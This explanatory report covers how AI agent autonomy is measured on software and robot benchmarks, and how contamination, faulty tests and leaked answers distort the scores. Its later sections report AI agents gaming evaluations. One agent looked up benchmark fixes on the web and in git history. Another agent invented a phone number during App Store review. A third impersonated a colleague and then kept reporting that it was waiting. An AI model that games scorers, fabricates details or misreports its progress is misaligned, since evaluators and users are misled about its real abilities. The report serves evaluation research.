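# Measuring AI autonomy on software and robot tasks, and whether benchmark gains carry over to open-ended work

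## What does it mean to measure an AI system's autonomy?

An AI agent is an AI model that works in a loop. It picks an action, such as running a command or editing a file, receives the result and picks the next action, until it hands in its work or runs out of time. Its autonomy is how much of a task it completes without human help, at a stated success rate. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method, to measure the autonomy of software agents and of robots that handle physical objects. One measure of autonomy is the time horizon from METR, a research group in Berkeley. It is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, note that industry leaders, safety organizations and policy analysts all cite the time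 horizon as evidence of rapid progress.

Autonomy can also mean the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user, as *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines it. The paper treats this as a design decision, since the same model can ask for approval at every turn or work alone until it has finished. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. These measure how far a system could get on its own, and rarely how independently it is designed to operate.

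### A software run and a robot rollout

A benchmark can turn a bug report that a user of an open-source program posted on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, into a task. The agent receives the text of the report and a copy of the code, and it can read files, edit them and run commands. It does this through the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions (some researchers call it a scaffold). *Lean4Agent* (2026) reproduces the instructions from one harness, which list the steps in order: write a script that demonstrates the bug, edit the source files, save the changes as a patch, inspect the patch for anything unintended, and submit it with a separate command. A log records the model's reasoning, its action and the environment's response at each turn.

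Few runs go that smoothly. An agent may look in the wrong file or make an edit that breaks another part of the program, then have to read the error message and try something else. Once the agent submits its work, a procedure called the scorer decides whether it did the task. For code, the scorer is usually a set of tests. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of GitHub issues, a patch passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the ones that already passed. If an agent crashes or exceeds its time limit, the bug-repair experiments in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) record an empty patch. Scoring also should not rely on what the agent claims. If a run ends with the message that a flight is booked, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

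An autonomy score measures the model and its harness together. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. A harness can also corrupt the record of a run. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) scanned the logs of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system. In 26 of those runs, a content filter had stopped the model in charge, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

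In robotics, the model is a robot policy, which turns camera images, the robot's own state and an instruction into movements. A rollout is one attempt by a policy at a task, from the start to success, failure or the time limit. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) shows several rollouts from a simulated benchmark of 120 tabletop tasks. In one, the arm lets go of a milk jug too early and misses the bin. It then picks up an orange, which is the wrong object, puts it in the bin, and still completes the task. Success depends only on where the objects end up, so the benchmark logs wrong grasps and dropped objects separately.

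On a real robot, a person has to reset the scene and judge the result. The time limit is also part of the scoring. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) ran 50 real rollouts for each task, policy and test condition at the Toyota Research Institute. The operator decided when to stop each real rollout, while the simulator stopped on a timer. On one task, turning a mug right side up, the policies did better on the real robot than in simulation. When the team cut the real rollouts off at the simulator's time limit, the success rate fell to a similarly low level.

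A software run and a robot rollout each begin with a starting state and an instruction. The system then takes a sequence of actions, using the result of each to choose the next, and the outcome is judged by a rule fixed beforehand.

### Steps, whole tasks, repetition and use

People often treat a benchmark score as a measure of four separate qualities. Capability on single steps means the system can do the parts of a task, such as finding the right file or grasping the right cup. Autonomy over a whole task means it gets from the instruction to the end without help. Reliability means it succeeds again when someone repeats the task. Usefulness means an employer gains from handing the task over, after paying for the system and for a person to check the work.

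A system can perform individual steps well and still not finish the task. On RoboLab's complex tasks, Physical Intelligence's policy π0.5 succeeded in 13.5% of rollouts but received 0.44 of the available partial credit. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that policies often understand part of a task and then fail in the final stages.

The success rate is the fraction of attempts that succeed, and results depend heavily on how many attempts the system gets. Researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k for the chance that all of them do. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 98% chance of at least one success in three attempts, and a 42% chance of three successes.

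The gap between solving a task once and solving it every time is large. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), agents attempted each of 507 business tasks twenty times. The open-weight model Kimi K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, but solved only an estimated 17.60% on all twenty attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.31% on a single attempt and 46.89% on all twenty. If Astra had the same 58% chance on every task, it would almost never succeed twenty times in a row, so it must be solving mostly the same tasks each time. On the programming tasks of *SWE Atlas* (2026), scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to succeed on all three attempts instead of at least one.

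Reliability also seems to improve more slowly than accuracy. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times per task on two benchmarks, one of general assistance and one of customer service, and found only small gains in reliability over 24 months of releases. Their definition of reliability covers consistency across repeated runs, but also whether an agent copes with a rephrased instruction and whether its stated confidence matches its results. Two benchmarks with one harness each are a narrow base for a claim about the whole industry. Reliability still matters in practice, because an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant whose work a person reviews, but unacceptable when it runs unattended.

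Chance affects all of these figures. A 95% confidence interval is a range around a measured rate, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments. For n independent attempts with a true success rate p, the interval extends roughly 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n) to either side. Near p = 50%, that is about ±30 percentage points for ten attempts and ±10 for a hundred. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a robotics review, gives an example with twenty evaluations per policy, in which an 18-point lead leaves a more than one-in-ten chance that the leading policy is the worse one. The review also repeats a warning that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. To claim that a policy handles unfamiliar objects, a researcher needs to test it on many objects, because a hundred attempts with the same one add little evidence.

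### Why long tasks are hard

Suppose a task has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If errors are independent and the agent never repairs one, it completes the whole task with probability 0.95 to the tenth power, about 60%. With twenty steps, the probability is 36%. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) reverse the calculation to find how many steps a model can complete before its success rate falls to a chosen level s. With accuracy p per step, the answer is ln(s)/ln(p).

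| Accuracy per step | Ten steps all correct | 100 steps all correct | Steps before success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | about 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | about 693 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. Task length can therefore grow quickly even when accuracy per step improves slowly, or at a slowing rate.

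Sinha and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration, and their own experiments show one way it is too optimistic. They gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and had them keep a running total as new words arrived, which requires no planning. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns fell further. Models that reason at length before answering largely escaped this effect, and GPT-5, then new, executed over 2,100 steps in a single turn.

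An agent succeeds more often if it can recover from mistakes, for example by changing its edit after seeing a failing test. If it catches and repairs half of its mistakes, it completes the ten-step task about 78% of the time instead of 60%. But *LEAD* (2026) points out that running every step in complete isolation makes local errors irreversible.

How often agents recover from a mistake depends a lot on whether they get any sign that they have made one. In the survival game of *ASIWorld* (2026), most agents eventually got past explicit errors, often after long trial and error, but they left out steps when no error message prompted them. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and placed the original mistake at a median of 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence of the mistake before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Wang and colleagues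 describe one agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A language model annotated the runs, and because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often agents catch their errors in runs that succeed.

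Robot policies face the same problem, though perhaps less severely than the formula suggests. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that compounding errors played a significant part when a policy had only 100 demonstrations to learn from, but a modest part with 200 or more. The number of steps by itself is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. It matters more whether the environment reveals mistakes and allows them to be corrected.

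### From a score to a claim about work

The claim that AI systems are becoming more autonomous usually rests on four steps: systems score higher on a benchmark, the scores form a trend over time, the trend reflects a growing general ability, and that ability carries over to real work. Any one of these steps can be wrong even if the others are right.

A benchmark score may count failed runs as successes or successful runs as failures. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) documents a simulated robot benchmark in which five of 200 scenes registered as successes after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had meaningfully acted, so a policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5%. Anthropic mentions tests in the software benchmark Terminal-Bench that could fail correct work because they looked for a script at a file path the instructions never gave. Two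 other problems are contamination, the presence of a benchmark's problems or answers in a model's training data or test environment, and reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scorer without doing the task as intended.

Measuring a trend requires scores that are comparable from year to year. When a benchmark saturates, the best systems all score near the maximum, so it no longer separates them and researchers have to move to a harder one with a different scale. The time horizon is meant to put easy and hard tasks on one scale, but the trend line still depends on which tasks researchers include and how they fit it.

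Whether a rising trend line reflects a general ability depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for qualities that nobody can measure directly, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) applies it to AI qualities such as "mathematical ability". According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a valid test should cover the important parts of the quality, and its results should correlate with tests of similar qualities and with no others. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checked these correlations for 56 benchmarks. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests, so BBQ accuracy may be measuring reasoning. A benchmark can also return the same score every time and still miss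 much of what it is meant to measure, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes. According to Kapoor and colleagues, there is reason to expect trouble with agents in particular, because a task precise enough to benchmark is also precise enough to optimize for, so training on tasks very similar to the test can raise the score without improving the agent's performance on other tasks.

The last inference, to real work, can be wrong in either direction. A capable agent may fail a benchmark task because of a CAPTCHA or a rate limit that a person could clear in seconds. An agent that succeeds on a benchmark may also do worse in a workplace. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that workplace tasks connect to other tasks and involve other people, that their goals shift along the way, and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the result is good.

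An open-ended task does not fully specify its goal, method or standard of success, and no automatic check can settle whether the result is good. Much real work is open-ended in this sense. Benchmark designers instead aim for fully specified tasks with checkable results. Anthropic's rule is that two experts should independently reach the same pass-or-fail verdict on a good task.

Developing an iPhone app and publishing it in Apple's App Store is much closer to open-ended work than a benchmark task such as fixing a GitHub issue until the tests pass. Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent the app task, and it got the app into the store with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. The exercise cost about $1,000, including $25 for development. Apple's acceptance is a clear result, but it does not establish whether the agent did the job properly. When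 the researchers read the logs, they found that the agent had invented a phone number for the review process, which no test of the app's code would have caught.

For a household robot, putting a banana in a bowl is a benchmark task, and a simulator can check where the banana ends up. "Clean up all the laundry" is open-ended because someone has to decide whether the jumper on the chair counts as laundry and how neat the result must be. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic scoring breaks down on such an instruction and that human judgment becomes necessary. They do not yet consider this a practical bottleneck because current policies score so low. The best one they tested succeeded in 28% of rollouts on their 120 tabletop tasks.

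## How are software agents tested, and how fast have their scores risen?

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) found an easy way to produce realistic programming tasks that a computer can mark. Open-source projects keep every past version of their code, along with bug reports (issues) and fixes. A programmer who fixes a bug submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes, and the project's maintainers merge it into the code if they are satisfied. Many pull requests also add tests for the bug. A merged pull request with tests therefore provides a description of the problem, the code from just before the fix, a known solution and a way to check other solutions.

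The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix, and kept only the pull requests where at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

### One task from start to finish

The agent works on the code as it stood before the fix and never sees the new tests. Its patch must pass every test in two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the real fix is applied. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the fix, and they check whether the patch has broken other parts of the program.

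OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reports that the function kernS, which turns text into a formula, crashes on the input (2*x)/(x-1). The error message shows that the program reads a variable called kern before giving it a value. An agent would usually run the function on the same input to reproduce the crash, open the file that defines it, find the path through the code that never sets kern, and fix it. The hidden test calls kernS on the same input and compares the result with the formula 2*x/(x-1). This test crashes on the old code and passes with a working patch. The scorer then runs older SymPy tests to see whether they still pass.

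A patch that handled only this input would also pass the new test, so passing does not mean the maintainers would have merged the patch.

Early systems struggled mainly to find where to make a fix, because the average SWE-bench project has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, and the average real fix changes only 33 lines.

### How OpenAI chose the 500 Verified problems

Programmers wrote these tests to check their own fix, and some of the tests reject any other fix. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user complains that a function ignores one of its settings. The developers decided that the function should still ignore the setting but print a warning. The hidden test passes only if the warning matches their wording exactly, and they agreed on that wording in a discussion the agent cannot read.

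OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers to remove such tasks. For each of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, three developers independently graded, from 0 to 3, how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI used the most severe grade on each question and removed every task that got a 2 or 3 on either, along with tasks that had other major flaws. Graders flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the full filter removed 68.3%. OpenAI concedes that the filter was probably too strict, since one harsh grader was enough to remove a task. From the roughly 540 remaining tasks, it kept as many as it could of those that would take an engineer over an hour, then added others at random to reach 500.

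Verified is fairer than the original benchmark, and also easier. The graders estimated that 196 of its 500 tasks would take an engineer less than 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) counted 161 tasks that require changing only one or two lines. With the same model and harness, GPT-4o's score more than doubled, from 16% on the full benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. OpenAI attributes the increase mainly to the removal of impossible tasks, because scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty.

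### Longer tasks and other ways of scoring

Deng and colleagues at the data company Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro to be harder than Verified and less exposed to leaked answers. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and the average reference solution changes 107 lines across four files. Anyone can download the 731 public tasks. Scale AI keeps another 858 secret so that it can check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones. The remaining 276 come from the private code of start-ups. The public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which require people who redistribute the code to do so on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect these licences to keep the code out of commercial training data, but outsiders can rarely check what an AI company trains on.

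Pro also gives the agent far more instruction than a GitHub issue would. One task is to add Google Books as a source of book data for Open Library, an online catalogue, and the instructions name the function to write and the file to put it in. The tests depend on those names, so an agent that chose different ones would fail even if its code worked. When the researchers left out the additional instructions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. Pro therefore tests whether an agent can build something that a person has specified in detail. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks are often less well specified.

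Terminal-Bench covers more kinds of computer work. Contributors write the tasks by hand instead of extracting them from GitHub. Each task has its own container (a sealed-off computer environment), a solution that a person has checked, and a set of tests. The first release, in May 2025, had 80 tasks, including configuring networks, analysing data and playing games. By version 3.0, in July 2026, agents could have to produce a database, a mathematical proof, an engineering drawing or a music score. The team now copies the agent's files into a second container for scoring, which makes it harder to tamper with the tests. Agents can use the internet, but the team tells them not to look for solutions to the specific task, and finds this "surprisingly effective".

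For version 4.0, in August 2026, the Terminal-Bench team gave agents eight hours for every task, repaired 19 tasks and removed eight. It removed two of the eight because all the latest models solved them in five out of five attempts, and two because their solutions had become public. The team also changed its version numbers to show which scores are comparable. If the first number changes, everyone has to rerun their agents, but if only the second changes, the team can regrade the saved work. The latest version listed in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* is 4.1, which has the same 66 tasks as 4.0 and updated scorers.

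ByteDance's Seed laboratory went further in length with *EdgeBench* (2026). Its 134 tasks took human experts 57 hours on average, and agents get at least 12 hours for each. They fall into six families:

- science and machine learning (39 tasks)
- systems and software engineering (36)
- combinatorial optimization, such as searching for a good schedule when there are too many to try them all (19)
- professional knowledge work (19)
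- formal mathematics (13)
- games and simulators (8)

On SWE-bench the agent hands in one patch and learns nothing from the hidden tests. On EdgeBench it can submit work repeatedly to a judge, which runs a hidden evaluation and returns scores or comments, and it can run its own tests in between. The result is a score from 0 to 100 that the researchers track through the run. Averaged over all tasks, the best score so far follows this curve closely:

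S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^β)

Here t is the time elapsed, Smax is the ceiling, tmid is the time at which the agent reaches half of the ceiling, and β sets how steep the rise is. If tmid is two hours and β is 1, the agent reaches 50% of its ceiling after two hours, 75% after six and 86% after twelve, so a score on such tasks means little without the time limit.

ByteDance Seed presents the curve as a scaling law, with an R² of 0.998, where 1 would be a perfect fit. A close fit is easier to get here because the best-so-far score cannot fall and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out the plateaus and jumps in individual runs. Three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points against 0.39 for ByteDance's curve. It is more impressive that curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted scores in the remaining hours to within a point.

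### The scores

In the original SWE-bench paper, from October 2023, the best model was Claude 2, which solved 1.96% of the full set. GPT-4o reached 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. By July 2025, according to SWE-bench, a harness of 100 lines of Python scored 65% on Verified. Stanford researchers report that scores on Verified rose from 60% to nearly 100% in one year, and OpenAI reports that scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI stopped treating Verified as a good measure of coding ability in February 2026, after an audit found leaked problems and faulty tests.

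Terminal-Bench scores have gone up and down because its makers keep replacing the tasks. Terminal-Bench (2025) reported a best result of 43.2% in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) introduced version 2.0, with 89 harder tasks, on which the best agents scored under 65%. On the repaired version 2.1, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% on Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard, and Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1* now lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 91.4%. On version 3.0, the best score fell to 34.4%.

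At the end of November 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro led Artificial Analysis's ranking on version 4.0 with 67.2%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%. One task is worth 1.5 percentage points, so about two tasks separate first place from third.

| Date | Task set | Model and conditions | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | SWE-bench, all 2,294 | Claude 2, one answer, no agent loop | 1.96% | Jimenez and colleagues |
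| August 2024 | SWE-bench, all 2,294 | GPT-4o, Agentless harness | 16% | OpenAI |
| August 2024 | Verified, 500 | GPT-4o, Agentless harness | 33.2% | OpenAI |
| September 2025 | Pro, 731 public | GPT-5 at medium effort, 50 turns and $2 at most | 23.3% | Deng and colleagues |
| May 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, 89 | GPT-5.5, Codex harness | 83.4% | Terminal-Bench |
| July 2026 | Terminal-Bench 3.0, 74 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex harness | 34.4% | Terminal-Bench |
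| November 2026 | Terminal-Bench 4.0, 66 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 67.2% | Artificial Analysis |

Agents have more room to improve on other benchmarks. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 tasks, and agents process an average of 27.2 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt. In June 2026, the best agents solved under 30% of the tasks.

### What else changed along the way

Claude 2 scored 1.96% without working as an agent. A search program picked files that shared words with the issue, and the model wrote a patch in one attempt, without running any code. In almost half of the tasks, a search that could supply up to 27,000 tokens of code missed every file that the real fix had edited. When given the right files, Claude 2 solved 4.8% of the tasks.

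Better harnesses alone produced a good part of the early gains. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 simpler tasks, OpenAI notes that GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early retrieval system and 28.3% with a harness called CodeR. The differences seem to be smaller now. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex harness and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the benchmark's neutral harness. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2. The two models are therefore nearly tied when each uses its developer's harness, but Fable 5 leads by 2.2 points when both use Terminus 2. Chen and colleagues list separating the model's contribution from the harness's as one of the field's open measurement problems.

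Spending limits can affect scores even more. The SWE-bench Pro series starts at 23.3%, which GPT-5 scored at medium effort with a cap of 50 turns and $2 per task. In the same paper's main results, which list no cost cap, GPT-5 scored 41.8% at high effort. Starting from that score, the rise to 80.3% is 38.5 points instead of 57. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% under the cap and 42.7% in the main results. On tasks from private start-up code, GPT-5 at high effort scored 15.7%, well below even its capped score on the public tasks.

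Leaderboards also mix different kinds of attempt. SWE-bench explains that its Verified leaderboard includes both simple agent loops and systems that produce several solutions and review them, and that a separate board compares models using a common setup. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses only the 484 of 500 tasks that work on its own computers. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* lists only the best harness for each model on its leaderboard, which favours models that people have tried in many harnesses.

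Scores also change when a benchmark's tasks are repaired. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed their ranking. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), there was no task that every agent failed after the repair.

The order changed between versions 3.0 and 4.0 of Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 were nearly level on 3.0, at 34.4% and 33.8%. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* reports 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 44.5% for Fable 5 on 4.0, in the same two harnesses. Both models were already on the market, so the difference must come from the revised tasks, the longer time limit or the run settings.

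The models themselves have improved. Snorkel AI, which helps maintain the benchmark, published results in October 2026 for many models on the same 66 tasks. The four Anthropic models below all ran in Claude Code.

| Model | Released | Score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Cost of the full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 23.6% | $6,500 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 44.5% | $7,300 |
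| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 53.9% | $6,100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 64.8% | $4,700 |

The score rose by 41 points in four months while the cost fell, so higher spending cannot explain the gain. Cost also fell between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which were released less than four weeks apart. Both scored 58.2%, but the run cost $3,300 for Astra and $600 for Sol.

This is much better evidence of progress than the rise from 1.96% to nearly 100%, but the tasks had been public since the summer, so the September models could have been trained on them. The error margins of about three points reflect variation between runs and don't account for the choice of tasks. If the 66 tasks are treated as a sample of a wider range of terminal work, the uncertainty could be as much as 12 points either way.

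### Why ten points are not always the same size

Even when the tasks, harness and budget are fixed, a percentage point doesn't represent a fixed amount of ability, because the score depends on the benchmark's mix of easy and hard tasks. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and by 12.7 points on 3.0. The same gap in ability produced a smaller lead on 2.1 because both models had already solved most of its tasks, which left little room for a difference to show. A single model's scores also vary widely between benchmarks. In October 2026, Snorkel AI listed Opus 5.5 at 64.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 39.3% on a set of senior-level engineering tasks and 16.6% on a set of multi-file code changes.

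Some statisticians would replace the percentage p with its log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100. A rise from 89% to 99% then counts as about six times as large as one from 50% to 60%. This may be more accurate when the last unsolved tasks are the hardest, but it would be badly misleading if they remain unsolved because their tests are faulty.

The graders' time estimates for Verified illustrate the problem. A hypothetical agent that solves every task that would take an engineer up to 15 minutes, and none that would take longer, scores 39%. Raising its limit to an hour adds 52 points. All the longer tasks, including those that would take more than four hours, account for only the last nine points. Real agents don't have such a sharp cutoff.

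## How much do leaked answers, faulty tests and score ceilings distort software benchmarks?

An agent's score on a software benchmark can overstate its programming ability if it saw the answers in training or found them during the test. Tests that reject correct work can hide improvement, as can a score already close to the maximum. Researchers have found all of these problems in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

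### Answers that models remember

SWE-bench takes its tasks from popular public projects, and AI companies train their models on public code. A model's training data may therefore include the issue, the fix and the tests for a task. Outsiders rarely see that data, so they check for leaks by prompting models for details they could only have memorized.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models the name of a project and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed fixing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks without seeing any code. On issues from other popular Python projects, such as NumPy and pandas, accuracy was at most 53%. About a quarter of the Verified issues mention the file, but o3 still got 70% of the others right.

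Some of this is ordinary familiarity with a project, since a programmer who had worked on Django for years could also guess where a bug was. Liang and colleagues collected newer issues from the same projects to separate knowledge of a project from knowledge of a particular fix. They deleted the functions that the real fix had changed and asked models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. In Claude Opus 4's functions, 34.9% of five-token sequences matched the real code on Verified tasks, compared with 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on other projects. The model therefore seems to have remembered the older fixes themselves.

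OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes more persistent questioning, in which GPT-5 had 15 turns per task to draw details out of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini reproduced a task's fix, including the exact lines changed, from only the task's identification number. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 could see the real fix and might have given parts of it away, so a second model checked the strongest cases for hints. OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks each model remembered.

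In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had human experts reveal each issue to a model piece by piece and note when the model produced a correct detail they had not yet given it. Every model tested did so on more than 65% of the Verified tasks and recalled part of the fix or the tests on more than 18%.

A model may remember a fix and still be able to work it out without that memory, so these percentages do not measure how many points memory adds. Chen and colleagues therefore disguised the projects. They renamed files, classes and functions, changed the order of definitions, rewrote the code around the bug without changing what it did, and reworded the issue. Django's QuerySet, for example, could become LedgerSuite. A translator converted the agent's commands back to the original names, so the original tests still worked.

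Scores on all 500 tasks fell by 6.0 points for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, 8.4 for GPT-5.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5.4-mini. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite lost 14.4 points, but on 300 tasks that the researchers had picked because they showed strong signs of leakage. Most of the drop came from the new names and almost none from rewording the issue. In one Django task, the agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same patch, mostly for navigation.

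LedgerSuite is also a worse name than QuerySet for a set of database queries, so the disguise might make the work harder for anyone. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports their explanation only weakly, because if the disguise had reduced the model's successes by the same proportion as on Verified, the model would have solved only four or five fewer tasks, a difference that could easily be chance.

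The models also scored well below their best. The evaluation company Vals AI lists GPT-5.4 mini at 73.0% on its SWE-bench leaderboard, while Chen and colleagues measured 46.8% with the same harness. The loss could be quite different for a model performing at its best.

Other researchers look for signs of memorization in the finished code. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), agents rebuild an entire program from a specification. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each had 24 to 30 tasks, out of 186, where more than half of the 12-token sequences they wrote also appeared in the original program. Eight other models had none. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) suggests giving a model the same problem in several separate sessions, on the theory that it will repeat a memorized solution every time. A model would also repeat an obvious one-line fix, so this method works best on problems with many possible solutions.

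Developers can also adjust their own scores for possible memorization. According to *SWE Atlas*, when Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it screened SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual (a version with other programming languages) for signs of memorization and excluded the suspect problems from its headline figures.

### Fresh problems

Researchers can check for memorization by comparing a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff, because it cannot have memorized a fix written after its training data ended. If it does much better on the older problems, memorization is a likely reason, though the newer ones may be harder. Testing a second model with a later cutoff can help distinguish these explanations. If its advantage over the first is largest on problems published between the two cutoffs, a general change in difficulty cannot explain the pattern.

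*Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites an early claim by SWE-bench's makers that difficulty did not depend on when an issue was resolved. But the best model in 2023 solved fewer than 2% of the tasks, so any difference would have been hard to detect.

*SWE-rebench* (2025) continues the comparison by automatically collecting new tasks from GitHub. Its team runs every model in the same simple harness with the same instructions. SWE-bench-Live also adds new issues over time. The table compares scores on SWE-rebench's 48 tasks from January 2026 with Vals AI's scores for the same models on Verified. Most of the SWE-rebench scores come from Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)*. For Opus 4.6, the table uses AI-Radar's figure from SWE-rebench's own harness, because the model's 52.9% score came from Claude Code.

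| Model | Verified | Fresh tasks, January 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 51.7% | 26.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.8% | 51.7% | 24.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 47.1% | 22.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 46.7% | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | 43.8% | 32.6 |
| GLM-5 | 71.4% | 42.1% | 29.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 69.4% | 41.3% | 28.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.0% | 37.9% | 32.1 |

The last column doesn't isolate the points each model owes to memory, because the harnesses and settings differ and OpenAI's developers had removed many unclear or unfair tasks from Verified by hand. One month's new GitHub issues may also be harder or easier than the previous month's. According to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench*, the same model, Opus 4.6, rose from 51.7% in January to 65.3% on February's 57 tasks. Gemini 3 Pro scored 46.7% in January and 56.5% in another round that SWE-rebench reports.

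With 48 tasks, the choice of tasks alone makes scores uncertain by about 14 points either way. The monthly results are therefore a poor guide to progress over time unless the team reruns older models on the new tasks. They are better for comparing models within one month, since all the models are tested on the same tasks.

### Answers left within reach

An agent that has never seen a fix may still be able to look it up. Most of these projects use git, which records every change to the code. If the test environment contains the full record, an agent can use one or two commands to find the change that fixed the bug. An agent with internet access can also find the merged pull request on GitHub.

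In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how often a coding agent looks up the fix. He works at Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own model, Composer. An AI auditor read 731 SWE-bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without knowing which had passed. It concluded that the agent had found the fix on the web in 57% of the runs and in the git history in 9%. Of the successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix.

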